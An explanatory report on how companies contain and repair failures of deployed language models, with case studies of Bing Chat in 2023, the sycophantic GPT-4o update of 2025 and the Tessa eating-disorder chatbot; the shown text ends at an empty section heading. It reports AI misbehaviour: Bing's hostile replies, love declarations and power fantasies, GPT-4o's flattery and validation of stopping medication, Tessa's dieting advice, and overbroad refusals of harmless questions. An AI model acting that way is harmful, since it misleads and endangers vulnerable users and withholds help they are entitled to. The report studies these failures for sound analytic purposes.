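# Domain-wide shutoffs and targeted fixes: how companies respond when deployed language models fail

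## What a company can switch off, and what it can repair

A deployed language model is one that people outside the company can already use, such as in a chatbot, a summary above search results or an assistant inside another product. When one gives false or harmful answers in public, the company can respond in two broad ways. A domain-wide shutoff withdraws the AI feature for a whole topic, kind of content or group of users, which blocks harmless requests too. A targeted fix addresses only the fault that somebody found, for instance by removing one query, source, instruction or behaviour, and leaves the rest running.

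The Guardian showed that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that a language model writes above search results, gave misleading normal ranges for liver blood tests. Google could have stopped summarising all medical searches, but in January 2026 it removed the summaries for two exact search phrases instead. Slight rewordings of the same question still produced a summary, according to the Guardian's story, which the Irish Examiner reprinted as *Google removes some AI summaries after users’ health put at risk*.

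Overblocking means refusing or withholding harmless, useful answers. A shutoff does this by design. Turning off AI Overviews for medicine would also turn them off for questions about how to remove a splinter. Recurrence means the same kind of failure returns after a fix, often under different wording or in another part of the product. Companies mostly reduce one error by accepting more of the other, but a poorly chosen shutoff can cause both by blocking harmless questions in one topic while the failure continues in another.

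How much overblocking hurts depends on what the user gets in place of the blocked answer. Someone who loses an AI Overview still has the ordinary search results, while someone who loses a chatbot may get a weaker model, a human helpline, or nothing.

### Where a company can act

A request to a chatbot passes through several parts that look like one system from outside, and the company can intervene at each of them.

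The company first decides whom to admit, based on age, country, subscription or past conduct. The interface is what those people see and can use, including the text box, the image button and the maximum length of a chat. In products where AI is an extra, such as search, a trigger (a rule or a model) determines whether a request gets an AI answer. A classifier, a smaller automated system, may then check the request and block it. If the request gets through, the product may fetch documents for the model to use, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. It also puts a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, before the user's text. The model computes an answer from its weights, the very large set of numbers adjusted during training, and another classifier may check that answer before it reaches the screen. The company can also replace the whole model with another version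 or turn the service off.

| Layer | What the company can do | How fast it works | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users admitted | Exclude an age group, a country or an account | Hours, if the company can tell who is who | Everything those people ask, harmless or not |
| Interface | Remove a button, cap the length of a chat, add a warning | Hours on the web, longer if users must update an app | Everyone who uses that feature; other routes to the model stay open |
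| Trigger | Stop AI answers for a phrase or a subject | Minutes to hours | Anything from one search phrase to all of medicine |
| Classifiers | Move a threshold, or train the classifier on new examples | Hours for a threshold, days or weeks for training | Every request or answer that resembles the target |
| Sources | Remove a page, file or database | Minutes to days | Only the answers that would have drawn on it |
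| System prompt | Add, reword or delete an instruction | Hours | Every conversation in that product |
| Weights | Train the model further | Weeks or months | Every product that runs the new weights, with side effects that are hard to predict |
| Model version | Put the previous version back | A day or several | All users of the model, who lose the update's improvements too |
| Whole service | Turn it off | Minutes | Everyone, and every product that depends on it |

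Companies rarely publish how long such changes take, so these times are order-of-magnitude estimates. The best public timings come from April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on 25 April and began a rollback on 28 April, replacing the faulty version of the model with the previous one. On 29 April its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that free users had the old version back and paying users were still waiting, in a post reproduced in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. OpenAI also changed the system prompt quickly. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted an OpenAI employee saying that a first fix to the prompt had gone out the night before.

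Repairs to training came with no such timetable. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* listed them among further steps, alongside new system prompts and guardrails. Willison (2025) gives a sense of the ordinary pace, noting in a later post that the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT had received five major updates since launching just under a year earlier.

The fast layers mostly leave the cause in place. A trigger hides an answer that the model would still write if the question reached it without setting off the trigger. A rollback removes the cause only if the fault came in with the latest update. If the older version has the same fault, the rollback takes a day or two and doesn't fix the problem.

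The choice of layer also doesn't determine how much the company withdraws. The same trigger can block one phrase or a whole branch of knowledge, and a classifier's threshold can be tight or loose. A company that says "we added a filter" may have applied a targeted fix or shut off a whole domain, depending on what the filter catches.

Many companies also can't reach every layer, because they rent the model their product runs on. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, the organisation that deploys a system can disable the affected application or cut off a compromised connection, while the model's provider can retrain the model, restore an earlier version or revoke access. A charity with a rented chatbot can rewrite the system prompt and add a filter. If neither works, its only remaining option is probably to switch the chatbot off, because it can't repair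 the weights.

### The toolbox of O'Brien, Ee and Williams

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives the most systematic list of options, with twenty measures that a developer can take after release. The report was written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and focuses on catastrophes, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen. It covers only models that the developer serves through its own systems, because nobody can recall weights that are already on other people's computers. Ordinary chatbot failures are far milder, but companies can respond to them with largely the same tools.

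They sort the measures into five groups:

- Limits on users: block particular people or groups, or keep access only for an approved list.
- Limits on frequency: cap the prompts that people can submit, the calls that the model can make to other software, or the number of users and applications.
- Limits on capabilities or features: shorten the stretch of text that the model can take into account, reset sessions, filter outputs, stop customers from training the model further, restrict how far it can act on its own, or try to train a dangerous ability out of it.
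- Limits on uses: forbid high-stakes applications, offer only narrow versions built for one task, or cut the model off from tools such as web browsing.
- Shutdown: pull the model from the market, power down the machines, destroy the model, or bar its return until an independent review approves it.

According to one footnote, training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous outputs without directly removing its ability to produce them. A failure may therefore recur when a request is worded differently, even after a change to the weights, the deepest layer of the model.

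O'Brien and colleagues borrow their procedure from cybersecurity and divide it into four stages. In the preparation stage, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds for acting, decides who has the authority to act, and agrees on fallbacks with customers. They mention Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line. Companies make much of the choice between a shutoff and a targeted fix at this stage, because they can't build a fine-grained control quickly enough once they need it.

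Monitoring means collecting evidence from tests, logs, user reports and the press, and sorting real incidents from false alarms. Thresholds that are too low lead a company to pull a model for no good reason. One suggestion is therefore to set a low threshold for gentle measures such as output filtering and a high one for shutdown.

Execution consists of containment, which limits the spread of the harm, and remediation, which repairs its root cause. Remediation can take much longer because the developer has to check that the repair works and hasn't broken something else. Meanwhile, customers who can't do without the service move to an older model, ordinary software or human staff. In recovery, the developer tests the repair, preferably with outsiders, decides whether to restore the service, compensates customers where appropriate and asks why nobody caught the problem earlier. The paper calls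 for an "extremely high bar" for returning a model to service if it has shown it can cause a catastrophe.

On this account, a shutoff is one way to contain the harm before the company fixes the model. If the company never makes the fix, it will go on blocking harmless requests permanently. Users will keep getting bad answers while engineers work if it starts on the fix without containing the harm first.

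O'Brien and colleagues expect developers to hesitate before taking these steps. Withdrawing a model breaks the products that other firms have built on it, which damages the developer's reputation and sends customers to less cautious competitors. Contracts may guarantee a minimum uptime, so a withdrawal can also cause legal trouble. Openly available models may soon match the withdrawn model anyway. Competition also tempts developers to play down risks before launch and rely on corrections afterwards.

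Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, when hardly anyone depended on either. The authors worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that are built into thousands of other products.

All of these pressures encourage companies to withdraw too little. The paper discusses the opposite pressure less, though it is surely real too. A company in the middle of a scandal has reason to switch off more than the fault requires, because the press reports bad answers but not the absence of good ones.

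Outsiders can't easily tell how often companies do either. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify the responses in 6,893 media reports of AI incidents of all kinds. They distinguish restrictions on what a system can do from restrictions on where and in what settings people may use it. Between 19.5 and 25.2 per cent of the reports, depending on the database, contained at least one of the two.

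That figure is not the share of shutoffs. Popchanovska and colleagues give one example of a restriction that is much closer to a targeted fix: a change in how ChatGPT answers questions about personal problems, together with reminders to take a break. Each database entry also relies on a single article, the first one linked to the incident, so a repair or a repeat of the failure a month later would usually not be recorded. Most retraining and other internal repairs are never reported in the press, and the study does not measure whether any response worked.

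### Scope and duration

Newer guides give more detail on how much to switch off, though *AI Security Priorities* still listed response playbooks in July 2026 as work for organisations to take up. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) matches containment to how a product works. If the model reads outside documents, the operator should quarantine the suspect source. If it remembers past conversations, the operator should clear the memory, and if it acts through tools, the operator should disable them. Before restoring the service, staff should try to reproduce the original attack. The framework is mostly about attacks, so it fits less well when the model is simply wrong. It tells responders to consider the business impact of containment but gives no method for weighing what users lose.

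The Japanese AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) gives the most detail on how much of a system to shut off. It rates a system on observability, or how well the operator can see what the system did and why, and controllability, or how precisely the operator can stop part of it. An operator with plenty of control but a poor view of the cause tends to shut off too much, because it can't tell which part to stop. For example, if a chatbot's database accidentally contains personal information, the operator can remove the file that holds it, but may have to shut down the entire system if it can't find that file. The guide advises isolating the "smallest possible unit" and keeping everything else running.

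This approach is sensible, but the evidence for it consists of hypothetical scenarios. It works for faults in a file or a tool, but an operator can't trace a tendency to flatter people to a component and isolate it. The smallest unit the operator could switch off in that case may well be the whole model version.

Finding the smallest unit also takes time, and the product keeps doing harm in the meantime. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to contain an AI security incident before working out which users, prompts and documents it affected. It says containment "should be reversible and prioritise stopping ongoing harm first".

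The two pieces of advice conflict only if a company treats how much to withdraw and how long to withdraw it as one decision. It can switch off a whole subject for a weekend while engineers look for the cause, then narrow the block to the part that failed. It can also block one phrase permanently. O'Brien and colleagues describe a fictional company that raises its hourly limit on prompts and then finds people using its model to run a campaign against a small country's government. The company restores the old limit, exempts approved customers in areas such as emergency services and energy, and keeps the limit in place for several months while it identifies the culprits and tightens its tracking. That restriction is fairly mild but long-lasting, whereas a rollback can affect every user but last only until a corrected version is ready.

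How long a shutoff should last gets less attention than how much it should cover. A pause with no condition for lifting it can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. O'Brien and colleagues and the Coalition for Secure AI both want tests and formal approval before a service returns, but neither sets a deadline for completing them. O'Brien and colleagues leave for future research the question of what a company should do when it can't resolve a risk and doesn't expect to for a long time.

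## Bing Chat in 2023 and the flattering ChatGPT update of 2025

In February 2023, Microsoft's new search chatbot, Bing Chat, scolded some of its testers and told one of them that it loved him. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT praise almost anything its users wrote. Each company had to decide how much to withdraw and for how long. Blocking a topic would not have fixed either problem, because the fault was in how the chatbots answered and could appear in a conversation about the date, a marriage or a business plan. Microsoft instead limited the length of every conversation, and OpenAI restored an older model.

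### Bing's first ten days

Microsoft released the new Bing to a limited group of testers on 7 February 2023. It combined web search with a chatbot that ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 language model. Problems appeared within days. The chatbot insisted that the year was 2022 and told testers who corrected it to "change their attitude", Fortune (2023) reported. When one user turned out to be a journalist, it wrote that it felt "betrayed and angry", according to Prakash (2023), in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*.

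The best-documented case is a two-hour conversation on 14 February with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times. Roose (2023) printed the transcript in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*. He began by asking about the chatbot's name, its rules and the abilities it lacked. He then brought up Carl Jung's "shadow self", the part of the personality that people hide, and asked the chatbot to describe its own without holding back. After his sixteenth message, it replied with a list of wishes to be free, powerful and alive. Later the chatbot called itself Sydney, an internal code name at Microsoft, wrote that it was in love with him and kept arguing that his marriage was unhappy. When he asked about buying a rake, it gave sensible advice, then returned to the subject of love.

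A filter intervened once, replacing a message in which Bing Chat had described fantasies about a deadly virus and nuclear access codes with a generic error. The filter apparently screened for dangerous content, so it did not block the chatbot's declaration of love.

Long conversations made this behavior more likely because of how the product fed text to the model. At every turn, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the system sent the model the user's latest message, the recent conversation, Microsoft's standing instructions and the top search results. The instructions stayed about the same length while the conversation grew. After an hour of talk about secret desires, most of the text the model was continuing was on that subject, so it was likely to produce more of the same. Roose guessed at something similar, but added that nobody may ever know exactly why the chatbot answered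 as it did.

In *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, Microsoft said it saw the problem in sessions of 15 or more questions and named two causes. The model could lose track of which question it was answering, and it sometimes copied the user's tone. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* later described the first cause in more detail, explaining that the model sometimes couldn't tell its own answers, the search results and the user's messages apart.

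The two causes need different remedies. The model gets more confused about who wrote what as a chat gets longer, so shorter chats should reduce that confusion. But the model can start copying the user's tone from the first message, and a length limit only gives the copying less time to escalate.

### The five-turn cap

On Friday 17 February Microsoft limited each chat to five turns and each user to 50 turns per day. A turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth, the user had to start a new topic, and the system cleared the earlier conversation so that the model wouldn't get confused. Microsoft said in its announcement, *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, that the vast majority of testers found their answers within five turns and that only about 1 per cent of chats had 50 or more messages.

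The chatbot also stopped discussing itself, a third change that users noticed on the same day, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness*. The block was crude. Bloomberg reporter Davey Alba found that the chatbot ended the conversation after prompts that mentioned "feelings" or "Sydney", according to The Star's *Microsoft Bing AI ends chat when prompted about ‘feelings’* (2023). Futurism reported that Alba also got a refusal after clicking on a follow-up question Bing had suggested about how it felt to be a search engine. The chatbot also refused technical questions about how it worked that it would have answered a week earlier, according to Fortune (2023).

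So Microsoft blocked all long conversations, as well as any discussion of the chatbot itself. Both are domain-wide shutoffs, although the first is defined by length. The ban on self-discussion covered the context of the most widely shared outbursts, but the chatbot could lecture people about what year it was without discussing itself.

Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* describes a backlash on social media, and after four days Microsoft loosened the limits slightly. Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions* announced new limits of six turns per session and 60 chats per day, and promised longer chats, which many testers had asked for. It also said users would be able to choose among three tones: Precise for short answers close to search, Creative for longer and chattier ones, and Balanced in between. The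 week before, Microsoft had suggested giving users more control because the chatbot tended to copy their tone.

Microsoft raised the chat limits further. On 24 February it also stopped counting ordinary searches towards the chat allowance, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023). A mistake in early March briefly cut the limit back to six turns per chat, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns*. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft executive, credited "steady progress with quality of experience" for the next increase, in a post reproduced by Digital Trends (2023). Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Sidebar In Stable Edge Browser & Bing Chat Limits Increase* (2023) and Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023) reported two more increases in March, and Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily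 turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023) reported the one in June.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per chat | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| By 7 March | 8 | 120 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| By 14 March | 15 | 150 |
| By 31 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

In October, some users still wanted conversations of 40 or 50 turns for work such as research papers. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the service, replied that nobody reached the limit of 30, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft executive says nobody hits the conversation limit of 30* (2023).

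### Who paid for the cap, and what it left alone

Microsoft's 1 per cent figure understates how many chats the cap affected, because it counts only those with 50 or more messages. If a turn is two messages, those chats ran to at least 25 turns, five times the new limit. *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions* (Comeau, 2023) cites a spokesperson who said that 90 per cent of chats had fewer than 15 messages. The other 10 per cent therefore ran to more than seven turns, and the cap would have cut off all of them. It would also have cut off chats of six or seven turns, so the share affected was at least ten times what the announcement suggested.

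Microsoft didn't publish what share of those long chats were going badly, but in the post of 21 February it wrote that the cap was a response to "a handful of cases". If that is right, nearly all the conversations it cut short were harmless. Some were surely no great loss, since testers in the first week were trying out a new product, and a few kept at it for two hours. People could also open a new chat with the same model or use the search engine around it, though they lost the context they had built up. That loss hardly matters to somebody looking for a restaurant, but it matters a good deal to somebody comparing sources for a paper.

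The refusals were harder to get around, because starting a new chat didn't help. Microsoft soon conceded that some of its restrictions went too far. In release notes about a week after the first increase, it reported improving chat behaviours that "would have unnecessarily constrained responses" or made the chatbot seem defensive.

Neither measure addressed false answers. Futurism pointed this out at the time and expected factual errors to be a much harder problem than the chatbot's moody replies. The chatbot had needed only one turn to get the year wrong. In April, Microsoft still warned that answers without support in the search results seemed more common for calculations, financial data, exact dates and prices. The company had planned to send the model four times as much source material for questions about things like financial reports, which was closer to a targeted fix.

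The outbursts mostly stopped. A year later, Roose wrote in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife* that he had since tested dozens of chatbots and found nothing close to Sydney. The cap can't explain this on its own, because his conversation turned strange at the sixteenth message and chats could again run to 20 turns from the end of March. One possible cause is a tagging system, mentioned by gHacks, that helped the model keep track of who had written what. The continued refusals and the daily changes to the product may also have contributed, but Microsoft never published a test that separates these effects.

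Microsoft's cap on chat length was a fairly good containment measure. The company imposed it within days, worked on the underlying cause, and loosened the cap in steps as the product improved, lifting most of the restriction within six weeks. The cap could have been better targeted from the start, perhaps at ten turns, since Microsoft had said the trouble arose in chats of 15 or more questions.

Roose thought Microsoft was right to rein in the chatbot, but he regretted that the rest of the industry, in his view, reacted by making chatbots bland and too quick to refuse. This is a columnist's impression, and he also attributed the caution partly to corporate customers, who won't tolerate outbursts. Still, he described a drawback that a count of shortened chats would not include.

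### Why Microsoft had no version to go back to

A rollback only helps if the earlier version doesn't have the fault. In February 2023, Microsoft had been offering the new Bing for ten days, and the earlier versions were no better, so it had no good version to restore that would have spared users both the cap and the refusals.

Microsoft spokesperson Caitlin Roulston said that Sydney was the old code name of a chat feature based on earlier models, which the company had begun testing in India in late 2020. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) describes a complaint that a user named Deepa Gupta posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022. Gupta wrote that Sydney became rude after it was compared with another robot, and that it answered a threat to report it with "You are irrelevant and doomed." Fortune couldn't confirm that the replies were genuine, but they look a lot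 like the ones testers got three months later.

The complaint also weakens Microsoft's explanation of why it hadn't seen the problem coming. The company wrote that internal testing wouldn't typically turn up such long and intricate chats, and its technology chief, Kevin Scott, told Roose that these things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Even if that is true, an apparent example had been on the company's forum since before the launch.

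Microsoft's remaining alternative was to remove the chat and leave people with ordinary Bing search, which was a respectable fallback. This would have been a larger shutoff, but it would have disrupted very little because the chat was a preview with a waiting list. The company evidently judged that a short chat was more useful to testers than none, which seems reasonable given how few conversations had gone wrong.

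### How ChatGPT became a flatterer

OpenAI did have an earlier version, since GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, had been running for almost a year when the company released its update of April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tended to tell people what they wanted to hear. When a user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential". It also warmly reassured people who wrote that they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*. OpenAI wrote that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

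OpenAI traced the fault to training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a new signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers assessed it separately. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, adds that reinforcement learning with several rewards tends to increase whichever reward is easiest to earn, and pleasing the user is easy.

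OpenAI published two reviews within a week. In the first, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, on 2 May, was much more open about testing. Before a release, the company ran automated tests, had experts chat with the model, checked for severe harms and gave the new version to a small number of users for comparison. The automated test results mostly looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discourage it. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on malicious users, but flattery harms users who have no bad intent.

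Some of the expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI went with the numbers, and later called that "the wrong call".

The two available accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Three said that before the release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. That version, known internally as HH, had won the trial partly because people who got it were more likely to return each day. If the employees are right, OpenAI had identified the problem and released the update anyway. Anthropic,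 a competitor, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

### Three and a half days

OpenAI watched the reactions over the weekend after the release and changed the system prompt late on Sunday. According to Willison's before-and-after comparison, it replaced an instruction to "match the user’s vibe" with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the old wording had not caused the episode and that the new wording was a stopgap until the rollback. The company wrote that the change was meant to mitigate much of the harm quickly, but gave no measurement of its effect.

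The rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours, because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable while it moved hundreds of millions of people to another model. Lambert estimates that the whole episode lasted about three and a half days. OpenAI spent the largest part of that time deciding whether something was wrong, and it changed the prompt within hours of the decision.

In theory, a rollback is a better response to this kind of fault than a shutoff or retraining. A shutoff would have had to disable half of what people use a chatbot for, and retraining takes weeks. Restoring the old model removed the update's effect from every subject at once and left all of ChatGPT's functions running. Users lost only a few days' worth of improvements, which they had hardly had time to rely on.

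CNN (2025) asked the restored version of ChatGPT whether the reporter was a god. ChatGPT first entertained the idea "in a philosophical or metaphorical sense" and then answered that no evidence supported a literal reading. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok answered no. One question proves little, but ChatGPT's polite answer fits what came out later.

The version that OpenAI restored, a late-March update known inside the company as GG, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman had publicly complained that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too flattering, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of them. OpenAI could have restored an older version but chose GG to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback removed the worst of the flattery, but a milder form stayed in the default model.

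It is hard to tell how much harm that did. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. Some of these conversations began before the April update, and a newspaper's collection of cases can't show which version of the model contributed to which crisis. The cases do show that the danger extended beyond the three and a half days that OpenAI's reviews covered. In August OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, the setting in which Bing had gone wrong two years before.

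Soon after the rollback, Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* whether the problem had been solved. OpenAI had promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and to let volunteers try some versions first. These promises applied to future models and did not change the one people were already using.

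### Later models

OpenAI fixed the training itself with GPT-5 in August 2025, more than three months after the rollback. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 models, cites OpenAI's account of GPT-5, which describes a reward signal aimed specifically at sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the new model was less validating and pushed back against delusions. A team from Common Sense Media and Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at spotting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that emerged over many exchanges. OpenAI told the Times that it had since made its safeguards in long conversations more reliable.

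OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, and many users disliked the change. People who missed the old personality objected loudly, and some felt they had lost a friend. The company brought GPT-4o back for paying users, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), and in October Altman announced a version of ChatGPT with a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o. The same month, the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). An old version that a company can still run is useful in an emergency, but customers can also demand it back despite its faults.

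Whether newer models flatter less depends on the test. Some older tests check, for instance, whether a model retracts an answer when the user pushes back. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran several older tests on four recent models and found rates of flattery at or near zero, with a maximum of 6.7 per cent. The paper treats this as a sign that the tests have become too easy. It also used ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten, readers had judged the writer to be at fault. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, went along with the writer's framing in half of them. Ten stories are very few, but larger studies point the same way.

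*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) put questions to 102 models from 17 companies, including the leading models of September 2026. Every model gave more considerations for the user's side than against it, and the study found no trend over time. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the average of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, so OpenAI's models may have been worse than most. Giving more supporting points isn't a fault in itself, since many people ask about good plans, but it's hard to attribute the same lean in every model to the plans alone.

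Progress can also reverse from one release to the next. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured three generations of Google's Gemini models and found an average sycophancy score of 1.43 for version 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0. The differences are small, but the newest generation was no less sycophantic than the oldest. This may be partly because companies also train their models to be pleasant. *Pander Score* (2026) cites a Nature paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, whose title states that training models to be warm "can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy".

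*AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) summarises, in Korean, a study in Science in which Stanford researchers compared 11 models with human advisers. The human advisers told people they were in the right 39 per cent of the time, and the models did so about 49 percentage points more often. In an experiment with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a flattering chatbot left people surer of themselves and less willing to apologise. They also trusted that chatbot more and were keener to use it again, so a company that chooses its next model by thumbs-up ratings and return visits will tend to choose a flattering one.

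## Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot withdrawn in a day

Tessa was a chatbot on the website of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), the largest American nonprofit for people with eating disorders. On 30 May 2023, NEDA took it offline, less than 24 hours after a user sent in screenshots of it giving her dieting advice. Two earlier complaints, in October 2022 and early 2023, had led only to small corrections. Tessa had begun as a program that could send only sentences people had written for it, and researchers had tested that version in a randomised trial. NEDA therefore seemed to have a safer version to go back to, which Microsoft had lacked with Bing Chat.

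### A course with prewritten replies

Tessa grew out of Student Bodies, an online prevention course based on cognitive behavioural therapy. The course worked better with a human moderator, but moderators spent more than 45 minutes with participants, according to MDedge, so the course was hard to offer widely. With 2018 funding from NEDA, a team including the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft of Washington University in St. Louis turned the course into a chatbot program called Body Positive, which had an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as media images, exercise and bingeing.

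*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) explains that the researchers wrote the replies in Tessa's course in advance, and that rules determined which one a user received. X2AI, a company later renamed Cass, ran the chatbot on its own platform, which also supplied a module for users in crisis, a function that recognised questions, and an algorithm that classified users' messages as positive, negative or unsure.

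Sharp, Torous and West (2023) argue in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* that because of this algorithm Tessa was never truly rule-based. They have a point, but the algorithm only helped choose between sentences that people had written, so the original Tessa could send the wrong sentence but couldn't compose a new one.

The team's trial, *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021), randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to the chatbot or to a waiting list and followed them for six months. Worries about weight and shape fell more in the chatbot group. The difference was 0.20 standard deviations at three months and 0.19 at six, which is small by the usual convention. Overall eating-disorder symptoms had also fallen more in the chatbot group at three months, but not at six. The trial found no difference in depression, anxiety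 or how far the women had adopted thinness as an ideal.

The most important result for judging the withdrawal is how many women stayed free of an eating disorder. After six months, the odds of staying free of one were 2.13 times as high in the chatbot group as in the waiting-list group (95 per cent confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). An odds ratio of that size can correspond to a fairly modest difference in numbers. For example, if 90 per cent of the waiting-list group had stayed free of a disorder, about 95 per cent of the chatbot group would have. That would still be a good result for a free text-message program.

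Evelyn Attia, a Columbia University psychiatrist who advised NEDA on research, told MDedge that the waiting-list comparison made it hard to know whether the chatbot was better than other interventions. The trial also offers little guidance about people who were already ill, because its developers excluded women who screened positive for an eating disorder and directed them to services that included NEDA's human helpline. But before the launch, Fitzsimmons-Craft told MDedge that NEDA would offer the chatbot to people who screened positive too. NEDA was extending Tessa to a more vulnerable group before anyone had changed the software.

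### What the transcripts contained

Chan and colleagues also examined what users typed to the chatbot, which received 52,129 comments from 2,409 people between September 2019 and May 2020. Seven reviewers read the transcripts every month for six months. Their most serious finding was that encouragement written for typical answers could praise harmful ones. When Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, one wrote, "When I was underweight and could see my bones." The reply began, "It is awesome that you can recognize a moment" of confidence. When Tessa asked another user for a small healthy-eating goal, the user wrote "Don't eat", and the chatbot suggested a pat on the back.

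The team replaced most of the praise with neutral wording. The user who proposed not eating would now get thanks for thinking about the question, a reply that no longer praises the answer but doesn't address it either. Other fixes caused new problems. After the team added a reminder for users who hadn't entered an ID, some people could no longer unsubscribe, and one typed increasingly angry demands for the messages to stop.

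From 10 March 2020 onwards, the reviewers read 26,305 lines of user comments and found only a few minor errors. They used no scoring guide and didn't measure how well they agreed with each other, so the count doesn't give a precise error rate. Still, it suggests repeated targeted fixes can work on a scripted chatbot, because its stock of replies is limited and a deleted line doesn't come back.

The reading took no more than 60 hours over six months. Chan and colleagues recommended continuing it even after a program was finished, because later changes could introduce new problems.

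### An upgrade that NEDA says it didn't know about

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022. Later that year, Cass upgraded its systems and gave Tessa an "enhanced question and answer feature", as Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, called it. The feature used generative AI, so Tessa could now write new answers. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) gives the most detailed account of what followed.

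The upgrade changed how Tessa handled questions its script didn't cover. The old version had been weak but fairly safe here, because it typically replied that it had no answer and steered users back to the course. A generative feature answers such questions, and people with eating disorders will naturally ask about food and weight.

Rauws said the change was part of NEDA's contract. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, said Cass had never told NEDA about it and NEDA would not have approved it. She also said NEDA had believed the original version was still running, according to *Eating Disorder Group Unaware of Chatbot's AI Upgrade Before It Went Rogue*, a Daily Beast summary of a Wall Street Journal story. Both could be telling the truth, since a contract can permit upgrades in general terms without anyone at the charity realising what a particular upgrade does.

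NEDA's behaviour in May 2023 fits Thompson's account. Its communications chief, Sarah Chase, had told reporters that the chatbot "can't go off script" and publicly called the first complaint "a flat out lie", according to Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong*. Writing that would have been reckless if she had known that Tessa could generate its own answers.

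*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* warns against assuming that a chatbot's results will stay the same after a software upgrade. A later commentary, *All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence*, cites the suspension as proof that flaws can occur despite validation in randomised trials. That is true in general, but Tessa's trial took place before Cass added the generative feature.

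### Two corrections and a withdrawal

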